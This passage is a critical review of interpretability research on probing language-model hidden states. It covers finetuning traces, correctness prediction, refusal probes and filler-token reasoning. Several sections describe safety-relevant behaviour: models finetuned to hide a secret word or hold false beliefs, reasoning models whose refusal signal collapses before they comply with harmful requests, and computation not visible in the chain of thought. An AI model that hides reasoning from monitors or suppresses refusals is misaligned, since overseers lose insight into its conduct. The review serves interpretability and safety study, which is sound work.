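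Hidden states can also reveal something about a model's training, even when the model reads unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models that had received extra training for narrow purposes, such as giving risky financial advice, believing false facts about baking or hiding a secret word. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts, subtracted one's middle-layer hidden states from the other's, and averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens. These states come from the start of a reading trajectory, with no question to answer or reply to predict.

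To interpret a difference, they inserted it into another run of the model and looked at which tokens became likely. For the model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks" and "investments". They also added the difference to the model's states while it answered ordinary requests, which made its replies resemble the training data.

They then gave both kinds of evidence to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had learned. The agent identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases after asking the models five questions, and in 82% without asking any. An agent without this evidence identified it in 39% of cases, even after 50 questions. Since the evidence included the altered replies, these figures don't measure how much can be learned from the hidden states without generating any text. A closer measure is the share of the 20 most likely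 tokens that were relevant to the purpose, which ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the model and the kind of training.

The method requires access to the original model and works best when the training data is unusually uniform. Mixing in one unrelated text for every ten training texts already weakened the traces considerably, and ordinary chat training left few or none. When Minder and colleagues restored the original model's values along the direction of the difference, the models predicted their narrow training data less well, so the trace helps them predict that data. But the trace is the same shift whatever the text, so it can't be used to predict whether a particular reply will contain bad advice.

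### A plan, an estimate or a correlate of the question?

A probe that predicts whether a model will correctly name the river running through a certain town might be detecting how obscure the town is, a property of the question that any reader can see. It might instead be detecting whether this particular model has retrieved a matching fact, which would make it an estimate of the model's own success. A probe that predicts the river's name might be detecting part of a plan, meaning a state that later determines what the model writes.

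Baselines that use only the question test the first possibility, and they can match or outperform probes. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* reports several cases where baselines using the question's words or length predict as well as the probe. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), models had to write conclusions from sets of premises. In tests of transfer, four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted correctness better than every probe of the hidden states just before the answer.

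A simple baseline may miss information in the question that a more capable model would detect, so in *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used other language models as the baseline. They trained linear probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, either from its own states at the last token of the question or from the states of a different model given the same question. If the probes detect an estimate specific to the model, its own states should give better predictions. Across three models and five datasets, the model's own states had no consistent advantage.

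But models tend to succeed on the same questions, so a sign that Gemma will succeed also predicts success for Llama. This overlap could hide whatever is specific to Llama. Ashuach and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on questions that only one of the two models got right. On these, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. The 5% probably overstates what the model's own states add. When only one model can be right, any sign of the other model's success in its states leads to wrong predictions about the first model, which lowers the score the advantage is measured against.

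A model may have little specific information about whether it will succeed until it starts working, which could explain why there is no advantage in mathematics. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied a looped transformer on a logic task and found that the prompt predicted little beyond difficulty, while the first tokens of reasoning predicted more. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested two models with around 70 billion parameters as predictors of success. Without seeing the answers, neither predicted its own success better than the other model did.

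Another test would keep the questions fixed and change the model. Researchers could train a probe, teach the model a few new facts, and check whether the probe's prediction rises for questions about those facts and no others. If the probe tracks only a property of the question, its prediction would stay the same. Comparing GPT-OSS-20B's three reasoning settings is a rough version of this test, but Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a new probe for each setting, so their results don't show how a fixed probe would respond.

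To show that a state contains a plan, researchers have to change the state and see whether the reply changes accordingly. Dong and colleagues leave this to future work. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, ran this kind of test on yes-or-no questions with five instruction-tuned models. They took the models' states at the last token before the chain of thought and computed the difference between the average state that preceded a "yes" answer and the average that preceded a "no". Scores along this direction predicted the final answer with an AUROC of at least 0.988 for spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, 0.81 to 0.96 for sports questions, and 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction, where a chain of thought helped most.

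When Cox and colleagues added this direction to the states during the reply, the models changed their answers more often than with random directions of the same length. In some replies, the model invented a reason for its new answer, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. In a reasoning model, neither kind of direction changed many answers. Because the intervention acted on every token of the reply, it shows that the direction can influence an answer while the model writes, but not that the state at the end of the prompt had already determined the answer.

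Another of their experiments suggests that an answer can be readable early and still change. When they replaced a correct chain of thought with one that contained a mistake, every model changed its answer on more than half of the anachronism questions, although the answers to those questions could be decoded almost perfectly from the prompt.

Steering tests a plan better than it tests an estimate. Pushing a state towards "yes" should produce a "yes" if the model uses that direction to answer, but raising an estimate of success need not make success more likely. This may explain the results of *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, in which Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 million parameters on arithmetic puzzles and probed it along its generation trajectories. Their probes predicted whether the final answer was correct with an AUROC that rose to about 0.94, but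 no steering direction they tried consistently improved the model's reasoning.

Of these studies, only Pal and colleagues intervened on the last prompt position alone, and they followed the effect for just a few tokens. To test for longer plans, one could swap the states at that position between two questions, then let the model write both replies without further intervention. If the answers switched, the states would have carried something like a plan. If they didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model can still attend to the original question and work out its answer again.

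## What becomes visible only while the reply is being written?

When a model samples its tokens and can reach several answers from the same prompt, its final answer becomes visible only as it writes. The evidence for other properties is weaker. Researchers have tracked correctness, refusal and endless reasoning through generated text, but few also tested the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. Without that test, a study can show that a signal changes during the reply, but not that it was absent before the reply began.

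### Regenerating a reply from each token

If a bookseller makes a 10% profit by selling a book for 27.50, the book cost 25.00, so selling it for 25.75 would make a 3% profit. On a multiple-choice version of this problem, Llama 3.2 3B calculated the cost correctly, but then wrote the word "loss" and chose "3% loss". *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses replies like this one to study how a model's likely answer changes as it writes.

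Their method, Forking Paths Analysis, comes from earlier work and starts with one complete reply. At each token position t, the researchers keep the text before t, try each of the most probable tokens at t, and have the model write many continuations. The probability of ending with answer A is then

o(t, A) = Σ p(w) · P(A | text before t, then w), summed over the candidate tokens w

where p(w) is the model's probability for token w. The values for all answers together form the outcome distribution at t. Suppose the model would write "profit" with probability 0.6 and "loss" with probability 0.4, and that 90% of continuations after "profit" reach the right answer but only 5% after "loss". The probability of a right answer is 0.6 · 0.9 + 0.4 · 0.05 = 0.56. If the decoding program picks "loss", it falls to 0.05 at the next position. In the real reply, the word "loss" at token 114 caused a similar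 collapse. Analysing one reply this way can take millions of generated tokens.

The probability of an outcome at one position is the average of its possible probabilities at the next, so it changes only because of which token was sampled. Even a perfect probe of the state at the end of the prompt could therefore reveal only the outcome distribution at the first token, so the lack of a separate test of that state matters little here. But Zur and colleagues selected questions on which the model's most common answer appeared in only 4 to 6 of 10 samples, so their examples don't show how often a single word decides the outcome.

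They also tested whether hidden states contain the outcome distribution. For ten algebra questions, they trained linear probes to predict this distribution from Llama's state at each token, and measured the error by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction. At layer 8, the error was 0.11, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer. When Gemma 2 2B read the same replies, probes on its states had an error of 0.19, so another model can recover most of this information from the text. Llama's states gave better predictions, perhaps because they contain information the text doesn't, or because Gemma is smaller.

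The probes were tested only on other tokens from the replies they had trained on, which makes the task much easier. Neighbouring tokens share almost all of their preceding text and usually have similar outcome distributions. In the bookseller example, a probe could do well by detecting whether the word "loss" had appeared yet, which would be useless for a different question.

To steer the model, Zur and colleagues took the average state over 500 replies that reached a given answer and subtracted the average over 500 that didn't. They added the resulting vector from token t onwards and counted how many more continuations reached the answer than without steering. Steering towards "3% profit" often worked before the word "loss" and almost never afterwards. On logarithmic scales, steering success correlated with the answer's unsteered probability at 0.57 in this example and 0.64 on average over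 four examples.

They conclude that models are easiest to steer while they are uncertain, but the correlation is with the probability of the target answer. When that probability is high, the model is not uncertain. If 95% of continuations already reach the answer, steering can add at most 5 percentage points. The drop after "loss" also has a simpler explanation than an internal commitment, because the text now makes a loss more likely and fewer tokens remain to steer.

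### When do correct and incorrect solutions separate?

Sun and colleagues compared correct and incorrect solutions to school arithmetic problems, which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote under greedy decoding. They measured how far the final-layer state moved between the starts of successive steps:

| Movement | Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions |
|---|---|---|
| step 1 to step 2 | 170.1 | 169.8 |
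| second-last step to last step | 79.9 | 75.7 |
| last step to answer marker | 115.0 | 101.6 |

Correct and incorrect solutions move about equally far at first, but the incorrect ones move less towards the end. Classifiers using features from the first two or three steps predicted correctness with an average AUROC of 0.61 to 0.63 across layers, while those using features from the end of the solution averaged 0.83, with a peak of 0.87.

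This study comes close to testing the prompt-final state. The prompt ends with "Solution:" and tells the model to begin with "Step 1:", so the state just before step 1 lies at or near the end of the prompt. Sun and colleagues report a score of 0.61 for this state combined with the state before step 2, but no score for this state alone. Random sampling can't explain the low score, because they used greedy decoding, which gives each prompt only one reply. A better probe might score higher. Lugoloobi and colleagues' prompt probes scored as high as 0.84 on success in mathematics, though with a different model and different problems.

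When the model reaches the answer marker, it has already written the whole solution, and the last step usually contains the result. A probe that scores high at that point may only be detecting mistakes that are visible in the text. The number of steps gave an AUROC of 0.65, and features of the model's output probabilities gave 0.77, but neither baseline uses the content of the solution. Training a probe on another model's states over the same text, as Zur and colleagues did, would show how much can be predicted from the text alone.

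In Sun and colleagues' experiments with several random seeds, the final state alone was enough to predict correctness. It scored 0.859, and adding the movement during the last step gave 0.853. These results don't support their argument that correctness lies partly in how the model reaches its final state, which they base on the fact that their late features include that movement.

The predictor also depends heavily on the format of the solutions. Its score fell from 0.87 to 0.73 on harder mathematics problems, and to 0.60 on school arithmetic problems whose solutions had no prescribed format. The second drop is more surprising because the predictor was trained on the same kind of problem.

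To test whether the late differences matter, the researchers nudged the model's states back towards the average correct path whenever the states strayed too far from it. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on problems with six steps and from 67.7% to 75.4% on those with seven, but hardly changed on shorter ones. These gains may rest on few problems, since the percentages are consistent with 13 more correct answers out of 171 and 5 more out of 65. The researchers report no comparison with random nudges of the same size.

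Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Divergence*, compared successful and failed conversations using only the prompt-final state from each turn, recorded at the end of the user's message. Their path therefore leaves out the states during the replies. In failed conversations, the change from one turn to the next reversed direction more strongly, with the average cosine between successive changes lower by 0.03 to 0.15 across six combinations of task and model.

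Failed conversations were also longer. Liang and colleagues say that taking one state per turn removes this confound, but a longer conversation's average still covers more turns. Comparing the same turn across conversations, as they also do for mathematics tasks, is a better control. Even then, a user's message may reflect an earlier mistake by the model, so the hidden state could differ because the user has complained.

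### Will the chain of thought finish?

Some reasoning models get stuck in loops and never give an answer. Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, studied this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They gave the model 200 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and stopped it after 10,000 tokens on each. The model finished its chain of thought on 113 problems and got 96.5% of those right. It got 11.5% of the other 87 right.

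In a second run, they saved hidden states at nine points between tokens 50 and 300 and trained linear probes to predict whether the chain would finish. The AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.62, with its highest value at token 50 and no upward trend. A baseline that used repetition and the model's uncertainty about each next token scored 0.53 to 0.60. The probes did better at eight of the nine points, and their average advantage over all nine was 0.035 (p = 0.063).

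Oladri and colleagues suggest that the model encodes whether it will finish well before this is visible from outside. They didn't test the prompt-final state, and a signal that is already strongest at the first point measured may have been there before the reply began. The problem's number in the competition turns out to be a better predictor than the probe. AIME problems run from 1 to 15 and tend to get harder. In the first run, the last five accounted for 41 of the 87 unfinished chains but only 18 of the 113 finished ones. A predictor that flags only these problems has an AUROC of

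0.5 + ½ · (41/87 − 18/113) = 0.66

and it needs none of the model's reply. Lugoloobi and Russell's probes on this same model's prompt states also tracked the difficulty of competition problems closely, with a correlation of 0.84. A prompt probe might therefore predict unfinished chains at least as well as the probes at tokens 50 to 300.

The scoring makes it hard to tell whether those probes found anything. Oladri and colleagues subtracted every AUROC below 0.5 from 1, so that 0.4 became 0.6, which raises the average score of random guessing above 0.5. Each of the five test sets had about 25 finished chains and 15 unfinished ones. Guessing would average about 0.58 if they adjusted the scores within each test set, or about 0.53 if they did so after averaging the five sets. The paper doesn't specify which they did.

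Both runs used greedy decoding on the same 200 problems, but 113 chains finished in the first run and 124 in the second. The paper attributes the difference to sampling variability, but greedy decoding involves no sampling. Small numerical differences between the runs may have changed some outcomes, which would limit how well any early probe could predict them. DeepSeek advises against greedy decoding for these models because it can cause repetition, so the loops may be less common in normal use.

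### What does averaging over the reply add?

In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) tested both the prompt and the reply, and found that the reply gave better representations. They asked Qwen3-14B to imagine what 1,024 image captions describe, recorded its final-layer states over 128 tokens of each reply, and compared these states with an image model's representations of the actual pictures.

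The comparison uses centred kernel alignment, which measures how well the similarities between every pair of captions in the language model match those between every pair of pictures in the image model. A score of 1 means both models arrange the items identically, and unrelated arrangements score about 0.

| Representation | Alignment |
|---|---|
| average over the reply's tokens | 0.41 |
| best single token of the reply | 0.29 |
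| average over the prompt's tokens | 0.18 |

Single tokens near the end of the prompt did about as well as the prompt average. These figures all come from the final layer, so the gap between prompt and reply is probably smaller than they suggest. Wang and colleagues found that prompt states match the pictures better at intermediate layers, while reply states do well in late layers.

Writing a reply seems to make information the model already has easier to find. Given a caption about Poolbeg generating station, Qwen recalls that this is a power station in Dublin, which the caption doesn't mention. In another test, replies began with "Let me recall what I know". Alignment rose sharply at this phrase, before the reply had described anything.

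The advantage over the prompt is not specific to generation, because it also appears in a reading trajectory, when a model reads a reply it didn't write. When OLMo 3 7B read Qwen's replies, its averaged states matched the pictures better than when it wrote its own. Qwen's replies were more accurate (OLMo placed Poolbeg in Canada), and the quality of the text apparently mattered more than which model wrote it.

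Because an average ignores order, shuffling the recorded states would leave the score of 0.41 unchanged. The average may beat single tokens because different tokens contain different information, or because their errors cancel out. Suppose each state is the same signal, with variance 1, plus independent noise with variance 4. A single state then has a correlation of 1/√(1 + 4) = 0.45 with the signal, while the average of 16 states has a correlation of 1/√(1 + 4/16) = 0.89, even though every state carries the same signal.

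Wang and colleagues argue that different tokens contain complementary information. When they added random noise to the averaged states, alignment fell, unless they had first paired the captions with the wrong pictures. This shows that averaging doesn't raise the score for unrelated data. But it doesn't rule out the possibility that errors cancel out, since the example above would give the same results.

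They also improved alignment by averaging representations from three independent replies to the same caption. Separate replies have no natural order, so the gain doesn't require order. Averaging over layers, by contrast, did no better than using the best single layer. To test the role of order directly, one could train a predictor that can use the sequence of recorded states, then measure whether it does worse when the same states are shuffled.

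### Refusal during the reasoning

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to distinguish refusals of harmful requests from ordinary replies, using the final-layer state at the last token of each training example. The probe was more than 95% accurate on held-out examples. They then applied it at every token from the start of a harmful request to the end of the model's reasoning, and treated its output as a refusal score.

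In reasoning models that often comply with harmful requests, the score rose, levelled off and then fell sharply over the last few tokens, the fixed template that ends the reasoning. In models that usually refuse, it fell little or not at all. Yin and colleagues conclude that the less safe models intend to refuse while they reason, and that something suppresses this intention just before they answer.

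The curve includes the prompt's tokens, but the study gives no separate score for the state at the prompt's last token. A high score also might not represent an intention to refuse. All the refusals in the training data followed harmful requests and all the other replies followed ordinary ones, so a probe could succeed by detecting a dangerous topic. The plateau would then mean only that the text was still about something dangerous, which would explain why the plateau is about as high in models that go on to comply as in models that refuse.

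At the end of the reasoning, the final-layer state has to predict the first words of the answer, and these differ between a refusal and a set of instructions. The fall may therefore mark the point where this probe can detect the decision, which could be later than the point where the decision arises. The reasoning does appear to influence the decision, because cutting the reasoning short made the fall smaller and refusals more common.

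Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, used probes to predict whether a model's response would be safe. They used only harmful requests, so the probes could not succeed just by telling harmful topics from harmless ones. They cut each chain of thought after every sentence and had the model answer from there, so each point had its own outcome. For the model s1.1-7B, probes on final-layer states had F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.69, 0.71 and 0.74 on three benchmarks, compared with 0.52, 0.52 and 0.65 for the best methods that used the chain's text.

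A probe applied after 20 sentences could also predict the safety of responses the model gave up to 50 sentences later. But the probe's advantage over a text classifier was less consistent in two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. By another measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, both methods scored 0.53 on one of these models, and on the other the probe scored 0.54 and the text classifier 0.61.

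This comparison of states with text does not include a probe trained on the prompt alone. A model may refuse requests about weapons more readily than requests about fraud, and a probe could predict refusal from the topic. Chan and colleagues tested their probes on new requests, but new requests can involve the same topics as the training requests. Training a probe on the state at the end of the prompt would show how much the reasoning adds to the prediction.

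### A direction can change its meaning

Applying one probe throughout a text assumes that the direction it uses keeps its meaning. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, show that this can fail. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, supplied each answer in turn, and trained a linear probe on the state at the answer token to tell true answers from false ones. For each question, they then computed

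margin = score of the true answer − score of the false answer

A positive margin means the probe ranks the two answers correctly. If the true answer scores 2 and the false one −1, the margin is 3. If the scores later change to −1 and 1, the margin is −2, and the probe now ranks the false answer higher.

The researchers were concerned that the probe might track which answer the model was expected to give, so they included training examples from an "opposite day", on which the user asks the model to reverse every answer. They then measured the margin before a conversation and after each turn, so this study does have a baseline.

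In one conversation, a model came to claim it was conscious. The margin for general science questions stayed positive, but it turned negative for questions such as whether the model has subjective experiences. The true answer to such questions is open to dispute, so Lampinen and colleagues also used a conversation in which the model promoted chakras and ended up calling itself a god. The margin also reversed in that conversation.

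Most of these were reading trajectories, because the researchers replayed conversations that Gemma hadn't written. The result was similar when Gemma wrote its own side of the conversation about consciousness. In both cases, they measured states at answers they had supplied between turns, not across the tokens of a reply.

The changes seem to depend on the role the model is playing. When two copies of a model argued for and against their own consciousness, the margin switched back and forth with the speaker. Clearly fictional stories had much less effect. So the probe may detect which answer fits the current role. Outside such conversations, that answer is usually the true one. The model may still represent the truth in another direction, and a probe trained within the conversation might find it.

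The same problem could affect any study that applies one probe across a whole reply, as Yin and colleagues did to produce their refusal curves. They trained their probe at the last token and applied it to earlier ones, so a change in score could mean that the model's tendency to refuse had changed, or that the probe's direction had come to represent something else. Training a separate probe at each stage of the reply would help distinguish these two explanations. If the separate probes predicted refusal equally well throughout while the original probe's score fell, the information would still be there in a different direction.

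## What shows across layers but not in the tokens?

A property can be missing from the tokens in two ways. It may be missing from the hidden states at earlier token positions, or from the words the model writes. The first happens, for example, when a language model reads about objects moving between boxes. The contents of a box become decodable only at the end of the prompt, once the model reaches the question. The second is more common, because a hidden state contains far more information than the one token it produces. A property can be missing from the words but present in the hidden states, since even meaningless tokens can have hidden states that contain information about the answer.

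### Objects moving between boxes

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that describe the contents of seven boxes, list up to 12 changes and end with an unfinished sentence about one box. A short version might read, "The key is in Box 1, the coin is in Box 2. Put the ring into Box 1. Move the coin in Box 2 to Box 1. Box 1 contains the". The model should list the key, the ring and the coin.

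A person could update a mental picture of every box after each sentence, or wait for the question and then look back. Tang and colleagues tested both possibilities, and also whether the model applies the changes one after another as it moves up the layers:

| | How the model would work | What probes at the last prompt token should find | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | updates all boxes while reading | the contents of every box | no |
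| H2 | gathers information on the queried box at the end | the contents of the queried box only | yes |
| H3 | applies the changes one by one, layer by layer | earlier contents peak in earlier layers | no |
| H4 | combines the changes in parallel | earlier and final contents peak at similar layers | yes |

To test H1 and H2, they trained linear probes on the prompt-final state at each layer. For each of 100 possible objects, a "global" probe predicted which box held the object, or that none did. A "local" probe predicted only whether the object was in the queried box. For objects mentioned in the prompt, CodeLlama-13B's global probes stayed below 0.3 (chance is about 0.12), while its local probes came close to 0.9 (chance is about 0.5). Llama-3.1-70B's global probes also did poorly.

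A global score just below 0.3 is about what H2 predicts. If the objects are spread evenly over seven boxes and the state contains only the queried box's contents, an ideal probe would place one seventh of the objects correctly and guess among the other six boxes for the rest, scoring 1/7 + 6/7 · 1/6 ≈ 0.29.

The local score is harder to interpret. If it is the share of correct answers, a probe that always predicted "not in this box" would score about 6/7, or 0.86. The researchers weighted the training to discourage this, but separate scores for objects inside and outside the box would be more informative.

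A model could also spread a running record of the boxes' contents over several token positions. Tang and colleagues therefore probed the sentences that describe the changes. They could decode the change itself, such as the removal of a particular object, but not the updated contents of the affected box. The reading trajectory thus contains the information needed for the answer, but apparently no running record of what is in each box.

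For H3 and H4, Tang and colleagues trained probes on the queried box's earlier contents. In the short example, Box 1 holds the key, then the key and ring, then all three objects. The probes for earlier contents did not peak in earlier layers, so the layers don't go through the box's contents in story order either. At the last token, the order across layers is the order of retrieval. For objects that are put into a box, attention in the middle layers first brings in information about where the relevant object is in the prompt, and later layers then fetch the object. Tang and colleagues suspect that the model can work this way because the prompt names every object that is moved.

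The strongest evidence for this account comes from the models' mistakes. The researchers found that a removal marks the object as removed without tying the mark to a box. If a prompt says to remove the hat from Box 0 when the hat is in Box 3, a model that works this way should wrongly leave the hat out of Box 3. CodeLlama made this mistake in 84% of such cases and Llama in 49%. Erasing the mark from the hidden state at the object's token, at the best layer, brought the object back in 66% of CodeLlama's failures and 59% of Llama's.

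But neither model was good at the task in the form used for probing. CodeLlama listed the full contents of a non-empty box correctly in at most 29% of cases, depending on the number of changes. Llama reached 91% after one relevant change when the prompt included two worked examples, but the probes used prompts without examples. A model that solves the task reliably might keep a running total, and so might a model given the question first, because it could then track one box while processing the prompt. The study also covers only prompts. A model that wrote out the boxes' contents after each change would put the running total into the text.

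### The answer at an intermediate layer

The logit lens applies the model's output step to intermediate layers to show how the highest-scoring next token changes from layer to layer. It often gives sensible results before the last layer because each layer adds to a running sum, which tends to keep the vectors in a similar format.

An answer can have the highest score at an intermediate layer and still not appear in the text. Suppose that after layer 20 "Paris" has a score of 3 and "Lyon" has 2, and that the remaining layers add 0.5 to "Paris" and 2.5 to "Lyon". (This ignores the rescaling that the model applies to a vector before its output step.) The final scores are 3.5 and 4.5, so "Paris" falls behind even though its score rose, and "Lyon" has a probability of 73% if there are no other candidates. Greedy decoding outputs "Lyon", and the text doesn't show that "Paris" was ahead at layer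 20.

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, found such reversals when they gave models classification examples with wrong labels. A prompt might label every vegetable as a sport, then ask about a beet. Averaged over 14 datasets, GPT-J's accuracy (corrected for bias towards particular labels) was:

| | Full model | Stopped after layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| wrong labels in the examples | 37.4% | 47.7% |
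| correct labels in the examples | 65.5% | 64.0% |

When the examples in the prompt had wrong labels, at least 10% of the answers must have been right after layer 16 and wrong at the end. Switching off only the attention heads in the later layers raised accuracy almost as much as stopping early, while switching off only the feed-forward parts hardly helped. Some of these later heads attend to the labels of similar earlier examples and copy them. The effect was much smaller in the two other models for which the paper gives the same comparison. It was 2.7 percentage points for GPT2-XL and 0.9 for GPT-NeoX, and the GPT-NeoX figure is within the margin of error.

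"Sport" is the label that continues the prompt's pattern, and the model is trained to predict text. The earlier layers may favour the ordinary label simply because they have not yet detected the pattern, so the model is not necessarily finding the truth and then suppressing it.

The lens also has technical limits. *interpreting GPT* points out that a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still produce the same output, but the lens would then return nonsense. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that in BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's top guess was often the input token in more than half of the layers. The tuned lens reduces such errors by training a correction for each layer.

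Even a well-calibrated lens shows only which tokens a hidden state would predict. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that a model may rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that the method is correlational, so a prediction decoded at layer 10 need not have influenced the final answer. Halawi and colleagues have stronger evidence of influence because they also removed parts of the model.

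### A correct pairing behind a wrong answer

A trained probe can find information that the logit lens misses. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave models lists of eight nouns, each paired with an action word, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one noun. The pairs were new in every prompt, so the models could not have learned them in training. They then trained linear probes to predict the correct action word from the model's state at the end of the prompt.

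On questions the models got wrong, the probes were right about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing at random among the eight listed action words. The average covers 14 models with enough errors to measure, and the probes' accuracy on individual models ranged from 8% to 65%. To check that the probes weren't just picking a prominent word from the list, the researchers kept the list fixed and changed the noun in the question. The probes' predictions tended to change with the noun.

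They also used the probes to correct answers. When a probe's answer differed from the model's, they pushed the state from the average for the model's answer towards the average for the probe's. This raised accuracy in all eight models, by 17 percentage points on average. It fixed between 10% and 67% of errors, depending on the model, while a random push of the same size fixed between 2% and 18%. The probe's answer was sometimes wrong, so the method also made 3% to 36% of the model's correct answers wrong.

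The correct pairing can be decodable from a layer path even when the model's answer is wrong, but this doesn't show that the later layers lost the information. A follow-up paper, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026), gives a counterexample. Suppose a model always gives answer A a score of 0, and gives answer B a score of −1 when B is correct and −2 when A is correct. The model always picks A, but anyone who sees B's score can work out the right answer.

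One experiment on Pythia-1.4B compared a decoder trained on the final-layer state with another trained on the model's scores for the action words. On 193 errors, the state decoder was right 14% of the time and the score decoder 18%. The state had no detectable advantage on the experiment's main measure either. The test has little power, because each prompt listed six action words and picking one at random would succeed 17% of the time.

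In another set of 272 questions that the same model got wrong, a probe at a selected layer was right on 225. On 78 of those 225, the model itself gave the correct word a probability of at least one sixth, so sampling several answers would often have produced it. In these cases, the pairing was present in the model's output probabilities even though its top choice was wrong.

Here too, probe accuracy depends on the layer. By the end of Pythia-1.4B's training, a probe on the best layer was about 32 percentage points more accurate than one on the final layer.

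The method works less well when a model has to track changes. On the box task, Ravulapalli and Chadha's probes recovered the initial contents stated in the prompt with an accuracy of 0.54 to 0.87, but the final contents with only 0.00 to 0.29. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that the models keep no running total. Their local probes did better on final contents, but those only had to give a yes or no for one object at a time.

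All of these answers are single tokens, so neither study by Ravulapalli and Chadha follows a generation trajectory. If the models had generated more tokens, some might have corrected their mistakes.

### Better answers after meaningless tokens

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, inserted filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, between a question and the model's answer. The filler was the same for every question, so a reader could learn nothing about the answer from it. The models had to answer immediately afterwards, without a chain of thought. With ten worked examples in the prompt, some did better with filler:

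| Model | Arithmetic | with filler | Multiplication | with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 percentage points on arithmetic, but the researchers could not insert the filler into its replies themselves, so selection may explain part of this gain.

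Depth only partly explains this, because each filler token also adds a column to the grid of hidden states. The extra columns let the model do more work in parallel, but they don't add the sequential steps that He and colleagues' cup problem required.

Baherwani and colleagues looked for traces of this work in Qwen3-235B, which did benefit from filler when counting variables in code. They averaged the hidden states over the filler tokens at each layer and trained linear probes to predict the correct count. From layer 15 of 94 onwards, the probes did better when the filler was a list of animal names than when it was Fibonacci numbers or there was no filler. The animal names had also improved the model's answers more. The probes could therefore decode information about the answer from the hidden states over the filler, even though the filler words contained none. These states belong to a reading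 trajectory because the researchers supplied the filler.

They then copied hidden states from a run with animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers. Copying them in the first 30 or so layers recovered more than 90% of the difference in accuracy, but copying them at a single token position was not enough. The useful difference seems to arise in the early layers and spread over many tokens. It might still be an indirect influence on later layers rather than a partial result of the count.

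Filler can also help without any hidden work on the question. In multiplication without worked examples, the gain remained when the researchers prevented the filler tokens from attending to anything before them, so the hidden states at those tokens could not contain information about the question. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler helps by changing how the model distributes its attention or by shifting token positions. Their probing results come from another task, so both explanations could be right in different cases.

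In another test, Claude Opus 4.5 had to write "N/A" instead of the product whenever the product was odd. Filler raised the share of odd products for which it did so from 33.5% to 44.5%. The last digits of the two factors show whether their product is odd, so the model could follow this rule without computing the product, although the paper describes the result as computing a property of an answer the model has not yet produced. Filler brought no significant gain on two harder rules, which depended on the product's remainder after division by 3 or 7.

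### Do layers or tokens predict correct answers better?

Damirchi and colleagues compared the two directions on the same text, though the text consisted of questions with ready-made answers. They fed the displacements (what each layer added at each token) into an LSTM, a small recurrent network, which processed them one token at a time and estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

They trained a classifier on one benchmark and tested it on others. The nine benchmarks include school science questions (ARC), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and choosing the right ending for a story (StoryCloze). With Llama 3.1 8B, the LSTM did better on average on unfamiliar benchmarks than a linear probe on the middle layer, for all eight training sets. Its advantage ranged from 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points, with a mean of 5.7. On new questions from the training benchmark, the LSTM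 did worse than the probe in three of eight cases.

The classifier trained on the harder ARC questions scored 96.9% on BoolQ, while the one trained on BoolQ itself scored only 85.1%, which is hard to explain. Excluding BoolQ reduces the first classifier's advantage over the probe on unfamiliar benchmarks from 8.8 to 4.2 points.

To find out where the gain comes from, Damirchi and colleagues also trained the LSTM on parts of the grid. The average accuracies on unfamiliar benchmarks were:

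| Input | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|
| linear probe, middle layer | 70.5% | 71.0% |
| LSTM, middle layer across all tokens | 70.4% | 70.8% |
| LSTM, final token across all layers | 73.7% | 76.1% |
| LSTM, all tokens and layers | 79.3% | 76.3% |

The column beat the row both times, and the row did no better than a simple probe. This is the most direct comparison of layers and tokens among these studies, but it is uneven. The column includes the upper layers and comes from the final token, which can draw on the whole answer through attention, while the row uses only one layer from the middle. A row from a later layer might do better. The row also contains what the layer added at each token, not the difference between one token's state and the next, so the comparison doesn't test velocity along the tokens.

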